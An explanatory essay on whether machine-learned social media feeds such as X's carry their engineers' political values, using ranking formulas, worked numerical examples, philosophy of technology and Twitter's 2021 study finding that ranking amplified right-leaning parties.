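# Political values in machine-learned ranking systems, and how far engineers control what those systems do

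## How a trained ranking system orders content and who decides what

A ranking system is software that picks items from a large pool and puts them in order for one user. Social media feeds, search results and mail filters all use such systems. Much of the ordering now comes from trained models, which engineers fit to records of past behaviour instead of writing every rule by hand. People on the left and on the right often accuse the same system of political bias.

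X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest case of a platform accused of bias in both directions. In *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article for the conservative site NewsBusters, Schneider (2025) complained that X still boosted liberals almost three years after Elon Musk bought it, and that "radical programmers" from before the sale still worked there. *Social media like X changes your politics*, published by Straight Arrow News in March 2026, described a field experiment in which X's feed moved users' opinions to the right. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies, told the outlet that the algorithm was "censoring certain types of voices". The feed cannot favor both sides overall at the same time, but both charges could have some basis, because Schneider was writing about the reach of accounts, including those of members of Congress, while the experiment measured changes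 in users' opinions.

Stray (2026) observes in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* that people have also long seen a political bent in Facebook, Google, TikTok, Reddit and YouTube, "usually from both sides". PR Daily's *By the Numbers* reported 2024 survey figures in which 93% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought it likely that social media companies censor political content they object to, and 44% of Americans thought the platforms favour liberals.

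### From a large pool to one feed

Most large feeds share a structure that Stray, Halevy and colleagues described in 2024 in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The group included academics and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. Before any ranking, moderation staff and software remove whatever breaks the platform's policies.

The system then gathers candidate posts with a fast, fairly crude search. In 2023, Twitter said its users posted roughly 500 million times a day and its software pulled about 1,500 of those posts for each request. On average, half the posts users saw came from accounts they followed and half from accounts they did not. To find suitable posts from accounts a user does not follow, the software represents each user and each post as a list of numbers and treats closeness between two lists as a sign of relevance. X (2026) documents the same division between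 followed and unfollowed accounts in its current code. The company published that code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and revised it in May. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

For each remaining candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. Twitter's 2023 model produced ten such probabilities per post. X now lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, blocking, muting and reporting.

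The model learns to make these predictions through training. Software compares the model's predictions with what users did, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of records. Nobody writes a rule that gardeners should see more posts about roses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the model in effect bases its predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts.

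A model of this kind can infer traits that users were never asked to provide. Some years ago, Netflix users complained that the thumbnails they saw seemed to match their race, and Netflix replied that it did not ask for race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, because the software can infer race, or something close to it, from viewing history. Likes and reposts probably reveal political leaning at least as clearly as viewing history reveals race, so a model with no field for party may still sort people roughly by party.

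Up to this point the system has only a set of probabilities for each post, and no order. The order comes from a weighted sum:

Score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … and so on for every action

A weight is the number by which the software multiplies a predicted action when it adds up the score. Actions that the company wants more of get positive weights; blocking, muting and reporting get negative ones, so a post that is likely to provoke them sinks. The sizes vary a great deal. In the code that Twitter released in 2023 a reply counted for far more than a like, as New York University's CSMaP noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

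X then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The software sorts by final score, keeps the top posts, runs a last filter for spam, gore and deleted material, and blends in advertisements. No employee sees a user's feed before the user does. Twitter's version of this sequence ran about five billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds each time.

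### What the system maximises, and what to compare it with

A system's objective is the quantity that its makers train or set it to maximise. A feed has two objectives, which arguments about bias tend to confuse. The prediction model's objective is accuracy, so it should forecast replies correctly whether or not replies are a good thing. The objective of the ranking as a whole is the weighted sum of these predictions, in which someone has decided how much a reply counts.

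Nearly all the terms in that sum are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. Companies care about revenue, whether people come back and sometimes civic goals, but Narayanan points out that none of these helps software choose a post for one user at one moment. Engagement can be used to compare individual posts. It serves as a proxy signal, a measurable substitute for something that can't be measured, as a reply might be for approval or interest. Stray and colleagues add the standard warning, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less accurate once people use it to make decisions that matter, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test.

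Researchers can only tell whether a ranked feed favours anyone by comparing it with another feed. They mostly use the chronological baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification is how much more a kind of content appears in the ranked feed than in this baseline. The comparison is convenient on X because users can switch the ranked feed off. Germain Gauthier, who co-authored the experimental study that Straight Arrow News covered, said this was why his team could study the platform without the company's help.

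The chronological baseline is not neutral, though. Newest-first is also an algorithm, as Narayanan argues, and accounts that already have a large reach do well under it too. It also rewards frequent posting. If one party's politicians post twice as often as the other's, they take up more of a chronological feed, and a ranked feed that narrowed the gap would be measured as amplifying the party that posts less. Measured amplification is therefore a departure from one particular ordering, and it does not by itself show that the ranking is unfair.

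### Two posts and one weight

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model predicts how a certain user will respond to two posts. Post A is local news, with a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is a partisan attack, with a 0.04 chance of each. The weight of a like stays at 1, and only the weight of a reply varies.

| Reply weight | Score of A (local news) | Score of B (partisan attack) | Which comes first |
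|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | A |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 | tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 | B |

The scores are equal when 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.04w, which gives a reply weight of w = 2. The local news item ranks higher until the weight passes 2, when the partisan attack overtakes it. The formula has no term for politics. An engineer who had never thought about parties could raise the reply weight from 1 to 10, believing that conversation is good for people, and every partisan attack would move above every local news item with numbers similar to these.

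So far this favours partisan attacks from either side. It favours one side over the other only if the two camps' supporters behave differently. Suppose an attack from the opposite camp has the same 0.04 chance of a like but only a 0.02 chance of a reply. It outranks the local news only when the reply weight exceeds 6. Between 2 and 6, the first camp's attacks outrank local news and the other camp's do not. At a weight of 4, the scores are 0.20 for the first attack, 0.14 for the local news and 0.12 for the opposing attack. The feed therefore favours one camp even though the formula treats both identically. Which camp gains depends on whose followers reply more, and that can change from one year to the next while the code stays the same.

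### Who has a hand in the result

Programmers decide only some of what a feed favours, though complaints about radical programmers assume that they decide all of it. Bundtzen writes in *Suggested for You*, a 2022 policy paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that company leadership sets the top-line numbers used to judge whether the ranking works, such as daily active users or average time on the platform. Ranking teams and their managers then choose the specific metrics to maximise. The leadership's choice is shaped by how the company earns its money, and Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive algorithm designers' decisions.

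Staff inside a company bargain over changes to its ranking system. Stray and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that wants a news feed to show more political perspectives. The team's change works but lowers engagement, so several groups of staff must negotiate over whether the added diversity is worth the loss. If the change survives, the team may set a numeric limit on how far other teams' later changes can undo it. The outcome may not match what any one participant wanted.

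Labellers also influence rankings, because software cannot measure "diverse" or "harmful" until people have marked examples. Early in 2021 Facebook surveyed users to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". As Narayanan recounts, the first successful model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook chose to deploy a weaker model that gave users' judgements less influence over the ranking.

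In 2010 Facebook's staff still set by hand how much a photo should count against a text post. Trained models have since taken over most choices of that sort, and platforms now steer largely through the weights in the ranking formula, which they change often, as Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their systems. In a simulated network he uses as an example, cutting the chance that users see a post by 10% hardly changed how far it spread, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. His point about effects is persuasive, but engineers and their managers still have as much control over the formula as they choose to exercise, and can change the weight given to replies, for example.

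The model trains on users' behaviour, and some users supply far more of it than others. Bundtzen cites research on 52 million users around Facebook's most active US pages and groups, in which the top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the observed interactions. If one party's supporters are overrepresented in that 1%, a ranking that learns from interactions will probably reflect that imbalance. Authors also watch which posts do well and adapt. According to a leaked Facebook note from April 2019, European political parties complained that the ranking forced them into "far more negative content than before", because engagement with their positive and policy posts had collapsed.

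Advertisers and governments put outside pressure on platforms. X's code takes into account which posts brands would not want to appear beside when it places advertisements. This affects where advertisements appear, not how posts score, but a company that depends on advertising has an obvious reason to keep such posts scarce. Legislators have spent a decade trying to regulate how platforms sort content, and R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that many of these efforts would give governments influence over what people read.

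"The developers" rarely refers to one person with one view. Much of what a feed does is emergent behaviour, which arises from training, data and use together without anyone having written it as a rule.

### Four claims inside one accusation

Someone who calls a ranking system politically biased may be making any of four claims. People switch between them mid-sentence, though each claim requires more evidence than the one before it.

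The most modest is output tilt, a measured difference in how a system treats content of different political leanings, whatever the cause. Counting can establish it if the counter classifies the content sensibly and compares it with a baseline. NDTV's *Are Meta And Apple Biased?* (2026) reported a charge of this type that Senator Marsha Blackburn made against Apple News in February 2026. She said it had featured over 400 articles from left-leaning outlets in a month and none from right-leaning ones. A count that lopsided needs an explanation, but it does not show the cause, how many articles each group of outlets published, or who sorted the outlets into left and right.

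Saying that the tilt has a design cause is a stronger claim. It means that some choice in the system produces the tilt, so a different choice would shrink or remove it even with the same users and posts. In the invented example, one could test this by setting the reply weight back to 1 and seeing how the order changes. Outsiders can rarely do that. Usually the most they can do is randomly assign people to the ranked feed or the chronological one, which can show that the ranked feed as a whole makes the difference, but not whether the weights, the candidate search or a filter is responsible.

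User behaviour also affects what a ranking system distributes. Stray finds evidence that right-leaning accounts get more distribution on X and thinks the likely reason is that right-wing accounts are fewer but larger, with more engaged followers. Even if that is the reason, the system's design is also a cause, since engaged followers increase distribution only because the system rewards engagement. Anyone who wants to blame just the design or just the users has to say which alternative design they have in mind.

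Value transmission is the claim that a system favours a political view because its makers hold that view. Evidence that the makers lean one way, such as their donations or posts, is not enough to establish this. There must also be evidence that their politics shaped the choice, meaning that people with other politics would have chosen differently under the same commercial pressures. A programmer on the left might raise the reply weight and thereby help the right. A design may also serve a value that none of its makers hold, so philosophers treat the values embodied in a technology separately from the opinions of the people who built it.

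Showing intention requires evidence that someone made a choice in order to bring about the political result, and did not merely expect it as a side effect of something else they wanted. The most obvious evidence would be an instruction, an internal message, a line of code that singles out a person or a party, or a test in which staff checked which side gained and then launched the change for that reason. Most such material is held inside companies. Stray guesses that Musk is not tilting X's ranking, but says outsiders cannot know. Accusers usually allege both intention and value transmission, but one can occur without the other, since an owner might tilt a feed to please a government whose politics he does not share.

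Schneider makes most of the claims on this list in two sentences. Saying that the platform favours liberals alleges output tilt, "boosting" hints at a design cause, and the mention of radical programmers brings in value transmission and perhaps intention. Companies usually respond, as NDTV summarises it, that algorithms operate without political intent and that user interaction largely drives what people see. This addresses the charge of intention but not the charge of output tilt. The point about user interaction also partly concedes a design cause, since someone at the company decided how much weight a user's reply would carry.

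## What it means for a ranking model to carry someone's values

People who complain about radical programmers assume that people can put their politics into software and that the politics stay there. Philosophers of technology debated this assumption long before social media, mostly using knives, bridges and farm machinery as examples. Stray and colleagues adopt a definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". People have values in this sense, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a scoring formula to have them.

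### The case that tools are neutral

According to the neutrality thesis, technology is neither good nor bad, and only what people do with it has moral or political value. The same bread knife can slice a loaf or kill somebody. Heyndels observes that philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt, who argued for it at length in 2014. Pitt accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but he denies that the things contain their values. He understands values as what motivates people to act, and a knife has no motives. He also argues that nobody could identify a value by inspecting the object.

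Ranking code seems to support Pitt's view, since a weight of 4 on replies is neither conservative nor progressive. He would look for the politics in the people who chose that weight and in the people who post and reply.

Pitt's view keeps responsibility with people, who then can't blame the algorithm. But it doesn't easily account for the invented feed of two rival camps, where raising the reply weight from 1 to 4 put the first camp's attacks above local news. The users and posts were identical at both weights, so a difference in use can't explain the change in order. Pitt could correctly answer that a person chose the weight. Even so, the feed's tendency to rank those attacks above local news remains after the engineer has set the weight, and people can measure it whatever they call it.

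### Winner's two kinds of political technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case against the idea that technology is neutral in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, which covers far more than political parties. He thinks a technology can be political in two ways.

The design of a device sometimes settles a dispute in a community, and another design would have settled it differently. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic moulding machines to his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000, to replace the skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time they had replaced those workers.

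Most of Winner's argument, however, does not require anyone to have intended a political effect. Researchers at the University of California spent decades perfecting a mechanical tomato harvester. It saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knows of nobody who calls this a plot, and two people who studied the controversy specifically cleared the developers of wanting to concentrate the industry. He still says the harvester embodies a social order, because agricultural research had favoured big agribusiness for decades.

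A ranked feed is more like the harvester than like McCormick's machines, because the weight given to replies can also favour one political camp without anyone intending it.

Winner's other category is the inherently political technology, which requires certain relationships of power, or at least suits them strongly, regardless of how people adjust its details. He argues that an atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command. Advocates of solar energy make the weaker claim that it suits local democratic control without requiring it. A large feed is arguably political in this weaker way, since it is convenient for one company to compute everybody's ranking centrally, although a platform could let users choose among rankings. "Political" here refers to who has power over the ranking, so anyone who cites Winner to show that a feed is liberal is using the word in a different sense.

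### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is supposed to be a plain case of deliberate design. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred low overpasses over Long Island's parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. According to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which Winner relied on, Moses wanted to keep out poor and Black people, who normally used public transport, and the overpasses limited their access to his park at Jones Beach.

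In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found that the account of Moses's intention rests on two conversations reported by Caro. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who described, almost half a century after the event, how he had measured a bridge with a yardstick, found eleven feet of clearance and inferred the motive. Joerges knew of no earlier source.

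He also found that American parkways generally barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, a practice dating from the carriage drives of the nineteenth century. The one apparent exception was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after long debate. Moses therefore followed the same practice as every other parks commissioner, and could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a lot, for traffic that the parkways excluded anyway. Black New Yorkers could also reach the Long Island beaches by other routes.

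Joerges doesn't clear Moses of prejudice. He thinks Moses shared the attitudes of the East Coast establishment and supported policies that left race and class relations as they were. Winner also stood by his position, writing in *A Baleia e o Reator*, a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, that evidence of Moses's embrace of segregation was by then widely recognised. Shapiro's testimony deserves some weight because he worked for Moses, but a recollection from decades later is weak evidence of motive. There is much better evidence for the nationwide ban on buses.

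Anyone can measure the height of a low bridge and, with more effort, the political tilt of a ranking system's output, but they can't tell from either measurement why someone chose the design. Joerges made progress on that question by asking what other people in the same job had done, and it is useful to ask the same about engineers.

### Bias and values in one feed

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, calls a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition can be applied without first establishing anyone's motives. A ranking that systematically favours one side is biased in this sense only if it is also unfair. One of the paper's main examples is a ranking, the list of flights in an airline reservation system. Its sorting rules favoured some carriers' flights, and travel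 agents tended to book from the first screen.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" sorts biases by origin. *Preexisting* bias comes from institutions or personal attitudes that predate the system, and it can enter deliberately or without anyone noticing. *Technical* bias comes from the limits and simplifications of the technology, such as a small screen or a formula that turns a human judgement into a number. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, when the users or their society no longer match what the designers assumed.

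All three kinds of bias could produce the same tilt in the invented feed. The bias is preexisting if the labellers who train an abuse filter mark rough language from the second camp more harshly than the same language from the first. It is technical if the crude search for candidate posts works badly on very short posts and the second camp happens to write short ones. It is emergent if both camps replied equally at launch but the first camp's supporters have made a habit of it a year later. A count of posts on the screen would not distinguish these cases, yet the company would have to retrain the filter in the first, repair the search in the second and reconsider the reply weight in the third. Only the first case involves the political attitudes of anyone who worked on the system, and labellers are usually not the programmers whom critics have in mind.

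Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel argue in *Can technology embody values?* (2014) that a technology embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its properties, because of that design, can promote the value in proper use. A sea dike embodies safety on this account. A bread knife can kill but does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. Embodied values differ from *intended* values, which the designers aimed at, and from *realised* values, which come about in practice. A single fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car embodies danger, since misuse or freak conditions may explain the crash.

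Suppose the feed's engineers raise the reply weight from 1 to 4 to encourage conversation, which is the value they intend. If the extra replies are mostly insults, the design has failed and the feed does not embody conversation. The first camp's attacks do gain an advantage, but on this strict account the feed does not embody that advantage, because nobody designed for it. If somebody had picked the 4 to help the first camp, the feed would embody partisanship, so two feeds with identical code could embody different values.

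In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects to such accounts because they make a technology's values hard to know and leave no room for those values to change. He looks instead at affordances, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. His objection is persuasive for feeds, whose makers usually keep their reasons private. It makes more sense to say that a feed embodies a value when its design tends to serve that value in normal use, and to require separate evidence that its makers intended this. By that standard, the feed with a reply weight of 4 embodies a preference for whatever draws replies, not for the first camp as such.

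The looser definition is even more attractive for systems that learn. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that self-learning makes AI systems more prone to unintended consequences and harder to control than older systems that combine people and machines. A model that retrains on new records can stop serving a value its designers built in, even if nobody edits the code.

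### Where YouTube's values come from

Outsiders have little access to the choices behind a commercial recommender, so *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2023) proposes approaching YouTube's system from several sides. In 2018 YouTube's chief product officer said that the system's recommendations drove over 70% of viewing time.

Rieder and colleagues look for values in what engineers learn before they join a company. Grundy, a book recommender that Elaine Rich described in 1983, had an explicit field for the reader's politics, with entries such as "liberal", and people classified the books by hand. GroupLens, a 1994 system that set the pattern for many later ones, replaced classification with comparisons of users' behaviour, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Engineers on the left and on the right learn this technique from the same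 textbooks. Rieder and colleagues see value judgements in it, because it risks treating people's preferences as inert and lets users' actions alone determine what an item is worth. They think this partly explains why recommenders struggle with misinformation and political extremism.

The conditions inside the company come next, including its business model and the law. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, limits what YouTube can do. The system in operation comes last, and outsiders can observe it by collecting its recommendations. Users matter here too. *Mapping Value(s) in AI* (Rieder, Gordon and Sileno, 2020), a shorter paper on the same project, says that platforms with billions of users do not fully control what happens on them, because recommendations depend on what people upload, watch, like and comment on.

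The 2020 paper also takes fourteen criteria for a good recommender from a standard handbook, among them accuracy, novelty, trust, diversity and privacy. None is a party position, but someone has to decide how much each one matters. A company that promises only to avoid harm still has to make such choices because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a rule against false news does not determine which true stories a news recommender should select. Rieder and colleagues mainly provide a research method, and they do not measure whether YouTube favours the left or the right.

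### Choosing which errors to accept

Philosophers of science have long argued that prediction is not purely factual, which implies that a ranking model's value judgements are not all in its weights and labels. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to declare a drug free of a lethal dose of poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

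An abuse filter shows how this works. The filter estimates the probability p that a post is abusive. Let a be the cost of removing a harmless post and b the cost of leaving up an abusive one. The expected cost of removing the post is (1 − p) × a, and the expected cost of leaving it up is p × b. Removal is therefore the better choice when

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose a filter estimates the probability p that a post is harmful. If removing a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a harmful one, the filter should remove posts with p above 0.5. If removing a harmless post is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9. More data can improve the estimate of p, but an engineer can't learn from it how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

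Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept any claim, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Feeds seem to be built this way, since a model predicts replies and a separate formula sets how much they count. Rudner had anticipated this answer, and held that settling on a probability already means accepting a claim on imperfect evidence. Heather Douglas widened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours, so researchers risked error before they reached a conclusion. Engineers similarly have to decide whether to count replies from suspected bots before they can train a model to predict replies. Jeffrey's point still has some force, though, because engineers can check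 predictions against an enormous number of actual replies, which leaves them less room for judgement than pathologists had with a few ambiguous slides.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson applied this debate to machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2023). She argues that values enter through design choices as well as through the data and what people do with the output. Her main case is software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a tool called COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in either group. When the groups' measured rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards. Johnson interprets the dispute as one about inductive risk, since each standard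 treats different errors as the serious ones.

As a political example, suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the abuse filter wrongly removes 40 of every 1,000 harmless posts from the first camp and 100 from the second, and that at 0.9 it removes 5 and 10. An engineer who chooses 0.5 over 0.9 because she takes abuse very seriously also widens the gap between the camps from 5 posts per 1,000 to 60, perhaps without ever having thought about the camps.

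### Biases that nobody wrote in

In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Johnson explains how a program can treat groups differently without any rule or data field that mentions them. If a lender deletes race from its records, postcodes may still carry much of the same information. Johnson calls features like this proxy attributes. Unlike proxy signals such as replies, which a company chooses to stand in for approval, a proxy attribute can stand in for a trait such as race without anyone choosing it for that purpose.

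The accounts a social media user follows may reveal their party, much as Netflix viewing history may reveal race. If users outside one political camp have rarely replied to its posts, the model will predict few replies from similar users in future. The software then shows them fewer of those posts, so they have fewer chances to reply, and the next round of training data appears to confirm the prediction.

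Deleting the follow list would be a poor remedy, because the model can also use it to predict who likes gardening. Johnson argues that the same dilemma arises in human and machine judgement, because relying less on proxy attributes risks making either less accurate. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution, so people have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Her account partly weakens the suspicion of programmers, because this kind of bias comes from patterns in users' behaviour. Engineers of any party would import it by training on the same records. Their own values are more likely to matter once they discover the bias and have to decide whether to act.

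### Why "not value-free" does not mean "partisan"

Even if Johnson is right that no ranking model is value-free, it does not follow that a model carries its makers' political values, though critics sometimes draw that conclusion. Many of the values in a feed, such as a preference for novelty over familiarity, have little to do with party. A Democrat and a Republican may well agree that removing a harmless post is worse than leaving a rude one up. Other judgements come from legislators, advertisers or the executive who set a target for daily users, not from the people who wrote the code. And an engineer who does act on her politics may end up helping the other side.

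In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguishes an *indirect* role for values, in which they help decide how much evidence is enough, from a *direct* role, in which they are reasons for the choice itself. She accepts the indirect role throughout science but would keep the direct role out of judgements about evidence, where it would amount to believing something because one wants it to be true. The argument from inductive risk establishes only the indirect role. Politics could still enter through the indirect role, for instance if an engineer minded wrongful removals more when they affected her own political side. But this would be a further fact about that engineer, and an accuser would need evidence for it.

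### Replacing the builders

One thought experiment is to replace the people who built the ranking with equally skilled people of different politics, while keeping the training data and business aims the same. If the order of posts does not change, the builders' politics made no difference, even if the system strongly favours one side. If the order shifts towards the new builders' side, that is evidence of value transmission. Joerges in effect applied this test when he compared Moses with other parks commissioners.

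Any two teams will differ for reasons unrelated to politics, such as habit or luck, so a fair test would need many teams from each political side. The difference between the two sides would have to stand out from the differences within each.

The invented feed shows when the builders' choices could matter. In it, attacks from both camps are equally likely to get a like, but the first camp's have a 0.04 chance of getting a reply and the second camp's have a 0.02 chance. The table gives the posts' scores at three reply weights.

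| Reply weight | Local news | First camp's attack | Second camp's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Suppose the company wants users to return as often as possible, and its experiments show that a weight of 4 clearly works best. Both teams will choose 4, and the first camp will benefit whoever is in charge. If the experiments can't distinguish between weights from 1.5 to 5, friends of the first camp can pick 5 and its opponents 1.5, and both can truthfully say that they met the target. But even the opponents can't lift the second camp's attack above the first's with this weight alone, because the gap between the two is 0.02 times the reply weight, which favours the first camp at any positive value. To reverse the order, they would have to add something else to the formula, which a colleague would notice more easily.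 The builders' politics can affect the order only where the data and the business aims leave them a choice, and their accusers rarely ask how much choice they had.

The test has serious weaknesses. Outsiders can't run it, and companies have little reason to. A change of owner or a mass departure of staff is an imperfect substitute because the business aims, the rules and the users tend to change at about the same time.

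Keeping the data fixed can also hide the influence that the test is meant to find. The records include labellers' judgements and people's responses to posts that an earlier ranking chose for them. If the first team's politics shaped those records, the second team inherits that influence, and the test wrongly suggests that the first team's politics had no effect. The test also takes the business aims as given, so it can't detect whether an owner chose them for political reasons. One could replace the owner and keep the programmers, but that would test an accusation against the owner rather than the programmers.

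The test also cannot detect values that both sides share. If all the engineers learned that past behaviour is the best guide to what people want, replacing left-wing engineers with right-wing ones will not change that part of the feed. The comparison with other commissioners has the same limit. It weakens the case that Moses had a special motive, but the parkways still excluded people without cars.

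Replacing the staff could change the feed's order even if the feed had never served their politics, because staff who fear accusations of bias may overcorrect and favour their opponents. Even a shift in the expected direction would not show that anybody meant to tilt the feed. People with different politics notice different problems, and a team may never have checked how its ranking treated users unlike themselves.

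## Twitter and X, where studies found a rightward tilt under two owners

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he removed the top executives, cut most of the staff and later renamed the service X. No other large platform has come much closer to replacing the people who built it. Researchers measured the political tilt of the ranked feed before and after the sale, and both times it favoured the right more than the chronological baseline did. But the two studies measured different things, and neither could establish why the feed tilted.

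### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old newest-first feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. According to The Conversation, the control group had about 11.6 million users and the ranked group about 46.5 million. The study's authors were Twitter staff and a paid consultant.

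For any set of tweets, the researchers counted the users in each group who encountered at least one of them, meaning that half of the tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. They then compared the two proportions:

Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

For example, if a party's tweets reach 10% of the chronological group and 25% of the ranked group, its amplification is 150%. An amplification of 0% means that ranking did not change the party's reach.

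The researchers identified 3,634 accounts of sitting legislators in seven countries and tracked their tweets from 1 April to 15 August 2020, counting only readers in each legislator's own country. They compared the largest mainstream party on the left with its counterpart on the right. In Canada, ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176%. It also amplified the party on the right more in the United States, France, Spain and Japan, by smaller but statistically significant margins. In Germany, the difference between the SPD and the CDU/CSU was not statistically significant.

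Ranking also helped parties on the left. Labour's tweets reached more than twice as many people in the ranked feed as in the chronological one, while the Conservatives' reached 2.76 times as many. In Britain and Canada, prime ministers and other members of the government sit in parliament, so the researchers repeated the analysis without top officials and got similar results. They found no consistent advantage for governing parties over the opposition. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about social media.

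Huszár and colleagues did not find this tilt for individual politicians. Some legislators gained as much as 400% and others lost reach, but an individual's amplification had no significant association with party. Party and individual results can differ because politicians in the same party may share an audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and each politician reaches 10 of every 100 users in the chronological feed, with no overlap, so each party reaches 20. The ranked feed doubles every politician's reach to 20 users. If one party's politicians now reach the same 20 users, that party still reaches 20, an amplification of 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different users, that party reaches 40, an amplification of 100%.

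In that example the software favors no individual politician, yet one party gains far more. Some of the tilt in 2020 may have arisen this way, from how ranking spread politicians' tweets across audiences. A rule that added points to every conservative account would probably have shown up in the figures for individual politicians too.

The researchers also studied about 100 million tweets that linked to articles from US news outlets. They sorted the outlets using published bias ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. Ranking amplified strongly right-leaning outlets marginally more than strongly left-leaning ones, but the details depended on the set of ratings. Ad Fontes tends to place left-leaning publications closer to the centre than AllSides does. Amplification also varied within categories. Under the AllSides ratings, the left category gained 12% overall, but Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed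 lost 2%.

Although Twitter assigned users at random, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that others had found in the ranked feed and shared. This made the two groups more alike, so the figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the ranked feed kept changing.

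When Twitter published the results, it said it had identified what was happening but not why, which was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine-learning ethics team, asked in a tweet quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content* (2021) whether the cause was unintended model bias, what and how people tweet, or both. Twitter's statement said amplification is a problem if preferential treatment results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. The two are hard to separate because the weights determine how much those interactions count.

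### A left-leaning staff and a right-leaning tilt

Twitter's own researchers found that its ranking amplified the Conservatives more than Labour and the Republicans more than the Democrats. NewsBusters (2024) attributed X's treatment of news outlets to "a radical remnant from the Jack Dorsey era", referring to the co-founder who led Twitter until 2021. Even if the site is right and Twitter's staff in 2020 leaned well to the left, their politics did not pass straight into the ranking, which would then have amplified Labour and the Democrats more.

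This is strong evidence against the simple claim that engineers pass their values on to the systems they build, but subtler versions of the claim could still be true. Left-leaning engineers might have reduced the rightward tilt, but only a comparison with another team's ranking could show this. Staff might also have let their politics influence moderation decisions. When Twitter suspended an account, its tweets vanished from both feeds, so the amplification ratio could not reflect their removal. The study therefore does not rebut conservative complaints about bans and removals in those years.

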